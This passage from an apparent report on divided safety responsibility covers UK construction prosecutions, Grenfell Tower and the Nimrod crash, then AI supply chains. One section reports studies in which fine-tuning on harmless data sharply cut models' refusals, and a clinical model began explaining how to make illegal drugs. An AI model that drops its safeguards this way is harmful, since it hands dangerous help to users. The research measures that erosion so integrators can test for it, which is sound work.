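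In October 2023 the court fined the hotel £200,000, Rocare £160,000 and Quadra £60,000. The hotel appealed, arguing partly that the fine was out of proportion to its turnover, and lost in March 2025. The hotel was the client and received the largest fine, but a count of convictions under the construction regulations would include only Rocare and Quadra, because the hotel was convicted under the 1974 Act.

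The case also shows why overlapping duties can be useful. The path's safety depended on the scaffold, the plan for the work and the hotel's decision to keep the route open, and HSE found that the companies responsible for these had not consulted each other enough. Any one of the three companies could have prevented the injury, and the others' failures did not save any of them from conviction.

### Why builders rather than designers?

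The little evidence available does not support the idea that designers simply obey the law more often. HSE's *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* describes research in which principal designers carried out an average of 13 out of 20 relevant activities, and compliance varied. Skipping some of these activities is not necessarily a crime, but principal designers would have to obey the law far more often to explain a ratio of 1 to 73.

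It may also be harder to connect a designer's mistake with an accident, because many decisions by other people can come between a drawing and an injury. HSE can prosecute without an accident, since the breach itself is the offence, and the Exmouth architect pleaded guilty although nobody had been hurt. But HSE still has to show that the designer should have foreseen the risk.

Some design choices are easy to link to the harm they cause. The architect Neil Vesma pleaded guilty under the 1994 regulations after workers who had to lift 36-kilogram blocks complained of severe back pain. The trade magazine Building called it a "rare ruling" because the architect was fined and the contractor was not.

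Fault was harder to trace when a window pane fell from a London penthouse in 2018. Early in the design process, somebody had changed the windows to open outwards, so a loose one would fall towards a pedestrian area. HSE found that nobody had effectively assessed this risk. Each window relied on one restrictor held in by a single screw, and the makers of the fittings had not confirmed that their products were suitable for these curved, made-to-order windows. To decide who was at fault, an investigator had to examine the work of the window designer, the fittings' makers, and the company that was both principal designer and principal contractor. Such investigations are expensive and may deter HSE from some prosecutions, though we can't tell how many from a list of convictions.

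The best-supported explanation is that inspectors mostly look at building sites, where a missing guard rail is easier to see than a failure to hold a design meeting. In the Cheshire case, an inspector found unprotected edges, damaged fencing and blocked walkways, and HSE began an investigation after discovering that four earlier visits to the developer's sites had also led to enforcement. According to DAC Beachcroft, HSE also tends to concentrate on the contractors after an accident, and may not take an interest in the principal designer for many months.

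HSE tried to correct this in its 2019/20 business plan, which made principal designers a priority and promised targeted inspections of them. However, none of the 75 convictions after 4 December 2019 on HASpod's list is for breaching a designer's or principal designer's duties. Some such convictions came after the list ends, including Quadra's and one that RICS, the surveyors' professional body, reports against the builder Glovers Court. Glovers Court ignored HSE's notices about fire safety and broke both coordinators' duties. Cases are slow, and more than four years passed between the accident at the hotel and the fines, so the list may end too early to show the plan's effect. Inspectors may also have dealt with principal designers through notices instead of prosecutions.

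Companies that hold both coordinator roles probably add to the imbalance. HSE can prosecute such a company for what its inspectors saw on site, and may see little point in also proving a failure at the design stage.

If regulators investigated AI products the same way, they would start with the clinic, where a patient took the wrong dose, and might never reach the model provider. Giving the provider a legal duty would not change that unless somebody also had the time and skill to examine the provider's work.

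### Do the regulations work?

HSE has reviewed the 2015 regulations twice and decided to keep them each time. It published the first review in September 2020. In the second, from 2026, it concluded that the regulations remain "fit for purpose" and that the roles they create have helped coordination, according to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*. HSE also found gaps in compliance but did not think they justified changing the law. It enforces these regulations and led their design, so it was partly judging its own work.

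In *CDM a decade on*, Gooding identifies the role of principal designer as the review's greatest concern. Many clients appoint one just before building starts, when it is too late to remove risks from the design. Some providers sell the service cheaply after a brief training course. People in the industry are unsure what the job involves, and the Building Safety Act has added to the confusion by creating a second role with the same name.

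Late appointment had already weakened the principal designer's predecessor, the CDM co-ordinator. Someone appointed after the design is finished can make little use of control over it.

The review also found that old problems persist. The 2015 regulations were meant to reduce paperwork, but companies still produce enormous safety files full of copied text, spread over several computer systems. Many clients still believe they can delegate all their responsibilities, and outside advisers sometimes encourage this belief. In *CDM 2015 review*, the lawyer Evans adds that some clients appoint whoever they worked with last time instead of the most competent candidate.

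According to Wustemann, the rate of non-fatal injuries that construction workers reported in surveys fell by 19 per cent between 2015 and 2025, from 3,080 to 2,500 per 100,000. There was no such fall across the economy as a whole, so a general improvement in workplace safety is an unlikely explanation. Wustemann considers it debatable how much of the fall is due to the regulations.

These figures are uncertain, partly because they are based on a small number of injured workers. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) takes them from a survey of about 31,000 households and averages them over three years. Construction employs 6 per cent of workers, and about 2.5 per cent of those are injured in a year. Assuming roughly one worker per household, each year's sample includes fewer than 50 injured construction workers, and three years' samples include about 140. Random variation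 alone could move the rate by 17 per cent in either direction. HSE finds no statistically significant difference between the latest rate and the rate for 2016/17 to 2018/19, so there is no firm evidence of improvement over most of the regulations' lifetime.

The regulations also took effect across Great Britain at the same time, so no similar group of sites remained under the old rules for comparison. Building methods, the mix of projects and the workforce may all have changed. HSE had fewer resources for inspection and enforcement during the period, so stricter policing is not an obvious cause.

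A short trend in deaths can mislead people about whether regulations work. Clark reports in *Construction deaths halve in two years* that 51 construction workers died in 2023/24, 35 in 2024/25 and 25 in 2025/26. This fall is probably too large to be chance alone, but the 2015 regulations stayed the same throughout. If they had come into force partway through, they would have looked very effective.

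### Decisions on high-rise buildings

Safety case reports for occupied high-rise buildings are a more direct test, because the Building Safety Regulator examines them before anybody is hurt. It also checks other duties, such as keeping residents informed, before it grants a building assessment certificate. The UK government moved the regulator from HSE to a new body in early 2026.

By 19 May 2026 it had decided 1,012 applications and refused 658 of them, or 65 per cent. The figures come from a freedom-of-information response quoted by Al-Khatib, in *The BSR Has Refused 31 of 37 Decided RTM Building Assessment Certificate*, who runs a company that sells compliance software. The results varied with the kind of principal accountable person:

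| Principal accountable person | Decisions | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Social housing providers | 139 | 50% |
| Local authorities | 182 | 20% |
| Companies run by residents or leaseholders | 133 | 18% |

The last group often consists of volunteers, so its low rate is unsurprising. But local authorities, which employ professional staff, did hardly any better.

The regulator does not track why it refuses applications, so it is hard to learn much more from the refusals. Some owners may have left out a document, while others may have had no good argument that their building was safe. A refusal does not close a building, and the owner can fix the problems and reapply. The 65 per cent figure also cannot be applied to every tall building, because the regulator had not yet told the owners of 11,717 of the 13,699 buildings on its register to apply.

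Applicants may be improving. Cascade Risk's *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases* gives an earlier refusal rate of 73 per cent, after 567 decisions, and says more than half of the refusals had led to enforcement action. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the regulator refused only about 55 per cent of the applications it decided in between.

The regulator has since proposed a new approach that would start with organisations that own many buildings, give smaller resident-run companies more time and support, and simplify the criteria, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Building safety update* (2026). Previously refused applicants may get a faster second assessment. These changes may well help, but they will make later approval rates harder to interpret, because more buildings could pass without becoming safer.

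The published figures also do not separate buildings with one accountable person from those with several. Comparing the two groups would be the closest available test of whether dividing a safety case makes it harder to get right.

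## Where do duties get lost between organisations?

Two studies of principal designers indicate which parts of a shared safety job people skip, and why. Official inquiries into the Grenfell Tower fire and the loss of an RAF Nimrod show that the result can be fatal. In each case, several organisations had a duty to find the same fault, and none of them found it.

### What principal designers leave undone

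In June 2023 HSE published independent research on how the role of principal designer works in practice. The researchers surveyed 849 people in the industry and took information from 20 organisations. According to the survey, principal designers carried out an average of 13 out of 20 activities, and all 20 on only 14 per cent of projects. The lawyers Desbordes and Moore (2023) give the details in *HSE's Research Paper on the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*.

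The gaps mostly involve temporary works designers. Nearly nine in ten respondents said that the principal designer collated the pre-construction information and liaised with the principal contractor. Only half said that it obtained the details of the temporary works designers, and 39 per cent said that it obtained the further information those designers needed. While 69 per cent agreed that the principal designer worked with the other designers to reduce risks, only 38 per cent agreed that it did so with temporary works designers.

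Temporary works are structures that builders need only during construction, such as scaffolding, trench supports and props. Suppose the clinic's builders have to cut a wide opening through an old wall to join the extension to the main building. Props must hold up the floor above until the new steel beam is in place.

1. A structural engineer designs the beam, and so knows how much weight the wall carries.
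2. Months later, the builder hires a specialist to design the props. The specialist needs to know the weight.
3. The engineer regards the props as the builder's business, since they will be gone by the time the building opens. The specialist assumes that the figure on an old drawing is still right.
4. The principal designer could put the two in touch, but thinks that its job ended when building started.

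Everyone here can reasonably account for their own job, but the weight never reaches the person who needs it. The task is easy to miss because it starts in the design phase and ends in the building phase, and each phase has its own coordinator.

On a construction project, the principal designer must by law liaise with the principal contractor for as long as its appointment lasts. *Performance Barriers for Coordination of Health and Safety during the Preconstruction Phase* concludes that the principal designer's duty extends to temporary works, although people in the industry disagree sharply about who is responsible for designing them. A report that the government commissioned after a series of deaths in the late 1960s and early 1970s had already recommended coordination between the designers of permanent and temporary works.

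The timing of appointments makes this worse. In the 2023 survey, 62 per cent of principal designers were appointed by the concept design stage, but 27 per cent were appointed later, after many of the key decisions. Some clients also end the appointment when construction starts. Respondents advised against changing principal designers, because information can get lost in the handover.

These figures are based on people's opinions of projects, which nobody checked against project records. Some small jobs may not have needed a separate temporary works designer, which would explain part of the gap between 69 and 38 per cent. But a general tendency to rate principal designers too generously or too harshly would have affected both figures.

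### Why coordinators struggle

*Performance Barriers* draws on the same 14 discussion groups that Ndekugri and colleagues used to find out who takes on the role. It sorts the obstacles into three kinds.

The first place duties get lost is with the client. Many clients appoint a principal designer as a formality, then provide too little time and money for the job. Others choose only the few services they are willing to pay for. One principal designer told a group that simply explaining to small clients what the work would cost was enough to lose the job.

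On a building project, a project manager may stand between the principal designer and the client, and control which meetings the principal designer attends. Large design firms often refuse the role of principal designer unless they are also the lead designer. Architects are especially wary of design-and-build projects, in which one contractor completes the design and constructs the building, because the contractor often changes the design to save money. A contractor that holds the principal designer role often subcontracts it to an outside adviser, who then has to challenge the company paying them.

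The third kind of obstacle is the principal designer's own performance. Some compile the files and attend the meetings but never question a design. They may know less about design than the people whose drawings they are supposed to challenge. Those who do know enough are often designing the same building, and then cost and appearance tend to take priority over safety. A client or project manager can also take away much of the principal designer's intended control while leaving them with the title.

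Participants also said that insurers sometimes refuse to cover the role. *Performance Barriers* suggests a 2021 court case as a possible reason. Multiplex, a main contractor, had subcontracted work that included a slipform rig, a moving mould for concrete walls. The subcontractor hired a consultant to design the rig, and an independent consultant checked the design for £3,978. The design was defective, and Multiplex replaced the rig at considerable cost. By then the subcontractor and the checker were insolvent and the designer had no insurance, so Multiplex pursued the checker's insurer. The court held that the checker had owed Multiplex no duty of care.

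That ruling protected the insurer, but it is bad news for anyone who relies on a checker hired by someone else. Multiplex relied on a check by a firm that it had not hired and that owed it no legal duty.

The evidence from these groups has limits. Most of the client representatives came from large public bodies, which are less short of money than private clients. HSE inspectors and other HSE staff took an active part in every group, which may have influenced what people were willing to say. The obstacles also can't be ranked using this method, so it is unclear whether a better client or a better-qualified principal designer would help more.

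### Grenfell Tower

Between 2012 and 2016 the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed Grenfell Tower in west London, had the building refurbished. The work included a new outer wall of insulation covered with panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The panels were the main reason a fire spread so fast on 14 June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes how the wall came to be built.

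The building regulations required the outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". No single product could guarantee this, because it depended on the panels, insulation, windows and the barriers in the gaps between them. In a safety case, this would be an interface claim. Official guidance gave designers two main ways to support it. They could choose materials that each met set limits, or rely on a full-scale fire test of the complete wall system.

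Most of the witnesses involved in the design either thought the project had taken the first route or did not know which it had taken. The project could not have used the first route, because neither of the insulation products on the tower complied with the guidance on combustible materials. None of the seven parties working on the wall had a safety argument for it.

Each of them took something for granted:

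| Party | What it took for granted | What the Inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| TMO (client) | Its advisers were dealing with fire safety | None of its staff seem to have read the fire consultant's drafts properly |
| Studio E (architect) | Building control would confirm that the design complied | Building control received out-of-date drawings |
| Exova (fire consultant) | A later version of its report would cover the outer wall | It never completed the report |
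| Rydon (main contractor) | It met its obligations by appointing others | It lacked the expertise to judge their work |
| Harley (cladding subcontractor) | Studio E was checking its drawings for fire safety | Studio E checked only that they matched the intended appearance |
| Makers of the panels and insulation | Customers would read the conditions attached to the products | Harley barely looked at them |
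| Building control (the council's inspectors) | Its job was to help applicants complete the work | The companies treated it as a safety net |

The architect's view comes from Bruce Sounes of Studio E, who was asked whether architects should check that drawings comply with the regulations and said he did not think so. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap* quotes this evidence. The makers' row in the table gives the most charitable reading of their conduct, since the Inquiry also found "outright dishonesty" among some manufacturers.

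People came close to the missing question several times:

1. In May 2012 a resident, Edward Daffarn, asked at a meeting whether Studio E had experience of tower blocks. It had never put cladding on a high-rise block of flats. The TMO apparently never answered, and never put the question to Studio E.
2. In November 2013 Exova issued the third draft of its fire strategy. All three drafts stated that the changes would have "no adverse effect" on external fire spread, and promised an analysis in a future issue to confirm it, as Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week five* reports. Three days before the third draft, Exova had told the TMO that part of its fee was still unspent, a sign that work remained. The TMO did not follow it up.
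3. In April 2014 Rydon agreed that it would be desirable to hire Exova for fire advice. From June to October the minutes of project meetings listed this as something Rydon had to do. Then the item disappeared from the minutes, and Rydon never hired a fire engineer.
4. On 12 November 2014 Claire Williams of the TMO emailed Rydon to ask about the fire performance of the cladding. Rydon did not reply, and she did not insist.
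5. In March 2015 Harley's design manager remarked, in a discussion of fire barriers, that the panels would probably disappear quickly in a fire. Only months earlier he had attended a presentation on cladding fires in several countries. He still did not ask whether the panels were suitable for the tower.

Siderise, which made the fire barriers, also warned the right company. It marked a "weak link for fire" on a drawing of the window fixings and sent the drawing to three people working for Harley. None of them passed the warning on or changed the design, and the wall was built with the weak link in it.

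The product documents also contained warnings. The panels' certificate stated that it could not by itself establish the fire performance of a wall containing them. The insulation's literature said the product was suitable for buildings over 18 metres only as part of a system identical to the one tested. These are assumptions of use, like the conditions that come with an axle counter or a chip, and somebody at Harley should have compared them with the design. The design manager received the insulation documents but did not send them to anyone for checking, and his director assumed he had read them.

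Later, when the insulation ran short, Harley ordered a different product and fitted it without telling Rydon or Studio E. Harley asked for permission months afterwards, and Rydon agreed without looking into the material. Nobody told Exova or building control that the final panels had a polyethylene core.

Several companies had a duty to check the critical decision, but each thought it was someone else's responsibility. Rydon's contract made it responsible for the whole design, including the work Studio E had done before Rydon arrived, although the manager in charge of the project seems not to have realised this. Harley's letter of intent incorporated the terms of Rydon's contract, but Harley did not read them. Studio E's contract also required it to check more than the appearance.

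Overlapping duties made it possible to convict all three companies in the hotel case, but they do not ensure that anyone checks for faults, and an outsider cannot tell from the number of reviewers how much checking was done. Suppose a project has three reviewers who each catch nine faults out of ten. If they work independently, together they miss 1 in 1,000. If two of them assume that the third has done the checking, they miss 1 in 10, and if each assumes that another has done it, they miss everything.

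Exova's very involvement gave the client and the design team "a false sense of security", according to a passage of the report quoted by Building. Exova told the Inquiry that its job was only to consider the conversion of the lower floors. The Inquiry did not accept this as an excuse and held that Exova should have found out what the panels were.

Clearer roles alone might not have saved the building, because the Inquiry also found widespread incompetence, and a company that knows it must check a wall can still check it badly. The Inquiry's evidence about the industry is limited because it examined one project closely. It thought similar failings were likely to be widespread but had no mandate to investigate them.

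### The Nimrod safety case

No single document at Grenfell set out why the wall was safe. The Nimrod aircraft had such a document, which took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers, as the barrister who led the official inquiry recalled in a speech (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and safety cases*). His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to three design changes:

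- In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air.
- In about 1979 its successor company connected further equipment to the duct.
- In about 1989 the same company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

Fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached the hot duct. The danger came from the fuel and the duct together, so an engineer who examined only the refuelling equipment could easily have missed it.

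Three organisations shared the safety case that should have caught it. BAE Systems, the aircraft's maker, was to identify and assess the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was the customer, and would deal with whatever remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the sequence:

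1. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". For many it offered only a vague recommendation of further work. The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was in both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job properly. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained.
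3. QinetiQ sent somebody who was poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully either. It accepted the work.
5. The team then classified the remaining hazards itself, and put H73 down as "tolerable".

In November 2004, some months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review considers that this should have been a "wake up call".

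All three organisations also believed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. That belief made reading the safety case closely seem a waste of time, since it could only confirm what everybody already knew. The companies at Grenfell reasoned similarly about materials they had used on earlier buildings. Past success is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence for a combination that has rarely come up.

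BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. It is right that the source of the fuel is uncertain. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and the Review lists three possible sources. But the duct ignited the fuel in all three cases, and the criticism of the safety case is based on what the three organisations wrote, read and signed.

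Dishonesty explains only part of the failure. BAE Systems hid the number of open hazards at the meetings, but anyone who read its reports could have found them. An informed customer and an independent adviser were meant to guard against a supplier overstating its work, but both relied on the impression the supplier gave them. On Crossrail, by contrast, a company that accepted a hazard from another had to supply the evidence for closing it, which is much harder to do without reading the relevant documents.

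### Seven ways to lose a duty

The same few failures recur in these cases, and each would have shown up under a fairly simple check:

| Failure | Example | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A task without an owner | Half of principal designers do not obtain the temporary works designers' details | Ask the supposed owner to confirm that the task is theirs |
| An assumption that nobody passes on | The insulation's limits stayed with Harley's design manager | Require a written answer to every condition |
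| An unannounced change | Harley substituted one insulation for another | Compare what is installed with what somebody assessed |
| A question that lapses | The fire engineer vanished from Rydon's minutes | Close an item only when it has a recorded answer |
| A late appointment | 27 per cent of principal designers arrive after concept design | Compare the date with those of the main decisions |
| A coordinator without authority | Project managers keep principal designers away from clients | Ask for a design that the coordinator has changed |
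| A sign-off that others take for a check | QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read | Ask the signer what they read and what they found wrong |

The last failure can also occur inside one company. Exova's internal review of its report on the condition of the existing tower added little, because a senior engineer approved the report as "fine" despite omissions and gaps (Inside Housing, *Fire engineer signed off Grenfell assessment as “fine”*).

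A client could test a reviewer more directly by planting a fault in the documents, as the clinic does with its nurses. A reviewer who returns the file without mentioning the fault has either not read it or not understood it. Finding an unsuspected interaction such as the Nimrod's would still require someone who understood the whole aircraft.

Little is known about how common each failure is. The survey gives rough rates for two of them, late appointments and neglected temporary works. The other examples come from discussion groups and inquiries into disasters, and an inquiry into a disaster will find failures. Many projects with the same failures presumably ended without harm, and nobody investigated them.

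The two inquiries drew different lessons about dividing the work. The Nimrod Review recommended that the ministry, as the customer, do its own thinking by bringing its safety cases in-house. It also recommended making them shorter and more focused, and calling them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and a new structure of duty holders, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009) in *Nimrod Review*.

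The Grenfell Inquiry accepted that no main contractor can employ every kind of specialist, and did not criticise Rydon for subcontracting. It wanted the main contractor to review the project decision by decision, identify who was responsible for each, and keep enough in-house expertise to judge the results. The review should have included the decisions Studio E made before Rydon arrived.

The ministry could take its safety case back because it owned the aircraft and could demand the drawings. A clinic that buys an AI assistant has neither advantage. It can still use the Grenfell Inquiry's remedy of naming owners for the duties, but only if it can find someone expert enough to judge whether those owners have done their work.

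## How do AI components from different companies fail together?

The Nimrod fire came from fuel and a hot duct in combination. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a similar problem in AI products and call it a cascade. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot:

1. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
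2. A classifier from another company reads all this as a mental-health crisis.
3. The employer's server attaches a crisis plan.
4. A language model writes a reply that treats the crisis as real, and the system files a formal report.

Each component may have done what its maker intended. However, Neumann and Singh's case is hypothetical, and their paper presents an argument without experimental evidence.

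*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring software, based on a review of research and regulations. It argues that a résumé parser may be unbiased on its own but add to discrimination once an employer connects it to a ranking tool and a cut-off score.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 30 of each would score at least 80 points, the cut-off for an interview. The parser records career breaks correctly, so a test of it would find nothing wrong, but another company's ranking tool deducts five points for each break. If the deduction pushes two men and ten women below the cut-off, the employer interviews 28 men and 20 women. The women's interview rate is then 71 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent minimum in the American rule of thumb.

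Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, because cooperating companies could send test applications through the assembled system and count who gets an interview, although it might take many more tests to find out why.

The best measurements concern simpler cases, in which one company changes a model that another company has already tested.

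### Instructions from several companies

A language model may receive standing instructions from its provider, more from the integrator, and then the user's message. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that companies can add to these instructions without seeing what the others wrote. They tested whether a fact's effect depends on where it appears.

The researchers tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model who it was talking to, either in the system prompt (which holds the standing instructions) or in the user's message, then asked it to describe each of 50 demographic groups. Software scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers calculated the gap between the most and least negative scores across audiences.

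The average gap was larger with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference reached 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was nearly zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

Decisions changed too. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios in which a model had to rank four cases by priority for help. In one about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second and third choices depending on where in its input the user was identified as Black.

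The comparison is flawed because the prompts differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. That extra instruction may explain much of the gap. The experiment also didn't combine conflicting instructions from several companies, so it doesn't measure how often such conflicts cause harm.

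### When an integrator retrains the model

An integrator can fine-tune a provider's model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Even when those examples are harmless, fine-tuning can weaken the provider's earlier training to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier research in which just 100 harmless examples could severely degrade a model's safety.

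Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data from up to five fields. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
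| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code almost eliminated them in one model and barely changed them in another. The provider therefore can't predict the result without knowing the integrator's data, and the integrator can't predict it from that data alone.

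The integrator's usual tests may not reveal the damage. Seth and colleagues also trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. Its score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its refusal rate on one standard safety test fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. It began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

Repeating general safety tests would have caught that problem, but not the one in their other case. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general tests fell by only four percentage points. But on questions about fair lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 67 to 96 per cent. They report that refusals of these questions fell from 8.3 per cent to zero. The fair-lending percentages all fit a test with 24 questions, so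 the model may only have gone from two refusals to none.

A refusal rate is only a rough guide to whether a clinic's patients are safe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the answers themselves, using 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of them, compared with 61.2 per cent for a medical version called UltraMedical and 4.8 per cent for another medical version.

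*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite for UltraMedical, which was consistently safer than the model it came from. Three other families of medical models became less safe. The two studies tested different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of test and grading software. Fine-tuned models sometimes produce incoherent text, which automatic graders judge unreliably.

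It is well established that fine-tuning can undo a provider's safety work, but there is no standard amount by which to reduce the provider's figures. Most of the evidence comes from small open models. The integrator therefore has to test its own fine-tuned model for the kind of harm its customer cares about.

A provider's choices can also restrict what an integrator can achieve. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers in two stages, first as a provider would and then as an integrator would. When they imposed a stricter fairness rule at the first stage, the final models lost more accuracy when made fair, even by a different definition of fairness. The integrator could retrain only the network's last layer, so one with more freedom might have done better.

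### When the provider updates the model

Integrators can request a model by a general name or by a dated version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using the general name as a design flaw, because the provider can point it to a new model and change the product's behaviour while the integrator's code stays the same. Dated versions prevent this, but according to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire them within 12 to 18 months of general release.

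A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail in cases that the old one handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) calls these failures regressions and counts them for models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, the regression rate from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash was 2.3 per cent, but another prompt produced much higher rates for nearly every family of models. The rate depends on the prompt, so a provider can't publish a single rate that holds for all its customers.

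Even 2.3 per cent could matter to the clinic, whose safety case allows a dangerous error in only 0.2 per cent of drafts. Most regressions would presumably be harmless, but if one in ten were dangerous, they would exceed that limit.

Returning to the old version is not always safe. The same study found that going back after a successful upgrade can cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade did. An integrator that relies on the new version's strengths would lose them.

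*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that could predict which cases an update would break, using six updates and six sets of test questions. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, but comparing the old and new models worked better for harder maths and code. No sign worked everywhere, so the clinic couldn't safely limit its checks to drafts the new model was unsure about.

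A model's behaviour can also change when its version appears to stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Even correct code fails this test if the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the same output would fail in a product that runs it automatically.

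Chishti and colleagues ran a small test with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. They suggest that Anthropic had silently changed something, but the evidence is weak because they used the public website, which doesn't show exact versions, and repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes gave different results anyway.

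Anthropic's own account of an August 2025 incident is better evidence. As Chishti and colleagues recount, the company found three bugs that had made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, although the interface customers used had not changed. One bug sent up to 16 per cent of requests to the wrong place, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

An integrator could have tested Claude Sonnet 4 thoroughly in July and still delivered bad answers in August, because a version name does not guarantee that the provider's servers run the model correctly. By then the integrator's tests were out of date, and a customer who noticed worse answers would have struggled to tell whether the cause was the model, the product or the customer's own data.

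### A braking system that was switched off

A fatal accident in 2018 shows how one company can remove a safety function that another has built and tested. On 18 March, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber disabled this braking whenever Uber's system was driving. One reason was that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals.

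Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It relied on the human operator, who was looking at her phone, to deal with emergencies. Volvo's tests of its own braking system did not apply because that system was switched off.

The Board identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber knew about the missing function, so the failure did not come from hidden information. Uber had replaced one company's protection with a person without making sure that the person would be watching.

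### What companies can see and what they feel responsible for

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see in its supply chain. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and buyers but may know little about the companies beyond them.

Suppose the clinic's integrator buys its safety filter from a specialist firm so that the filter won't share the assistant's weaknesses, but the firm has built the filter on the same provider's model that the assistant uses. The integrator assumes that its two suppliers' components fail independently, and the provider has no reason to connect the integrator with the specialist. If the model has never learned that two medicines are dangerous together, the assistant may recommend them and the filter may let the answer through.

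Hopkins and colleagues show this in a diagram of components and the links between them. A company that can see only a certain number of steps up the chain cannot see interactions farther up. Better maps would help, but according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, researchers have still documented relatively little about who depends on whom.

Asking suppliers for more information also has limits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why users may not know about a risk: the supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier doesn't know about it either, or it arises only when several companies' technologies interact. Asking the supplier to disclose more helps only in the first case.

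Information can also become less accurate as companies pass it on. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with explanations of hiring decisions. The explanations estimate how much a small change in an applicant's details would change the final score. A company that can't examine its supplier's model has to combine the supplier's explanation with its own.

Suppose a parser's score rises by two points for each year of experience, and a ranking tool's score rises by three points for each point from the parser. Multiplying the two gives a rise of six points in the ranking score per year of experience. If both companies overstate their figures by 10 per cent, the combined figure is 21 per cent too high. With five companies in a chain, each overstating by 10 per cent, it would be 61 per cent too high.

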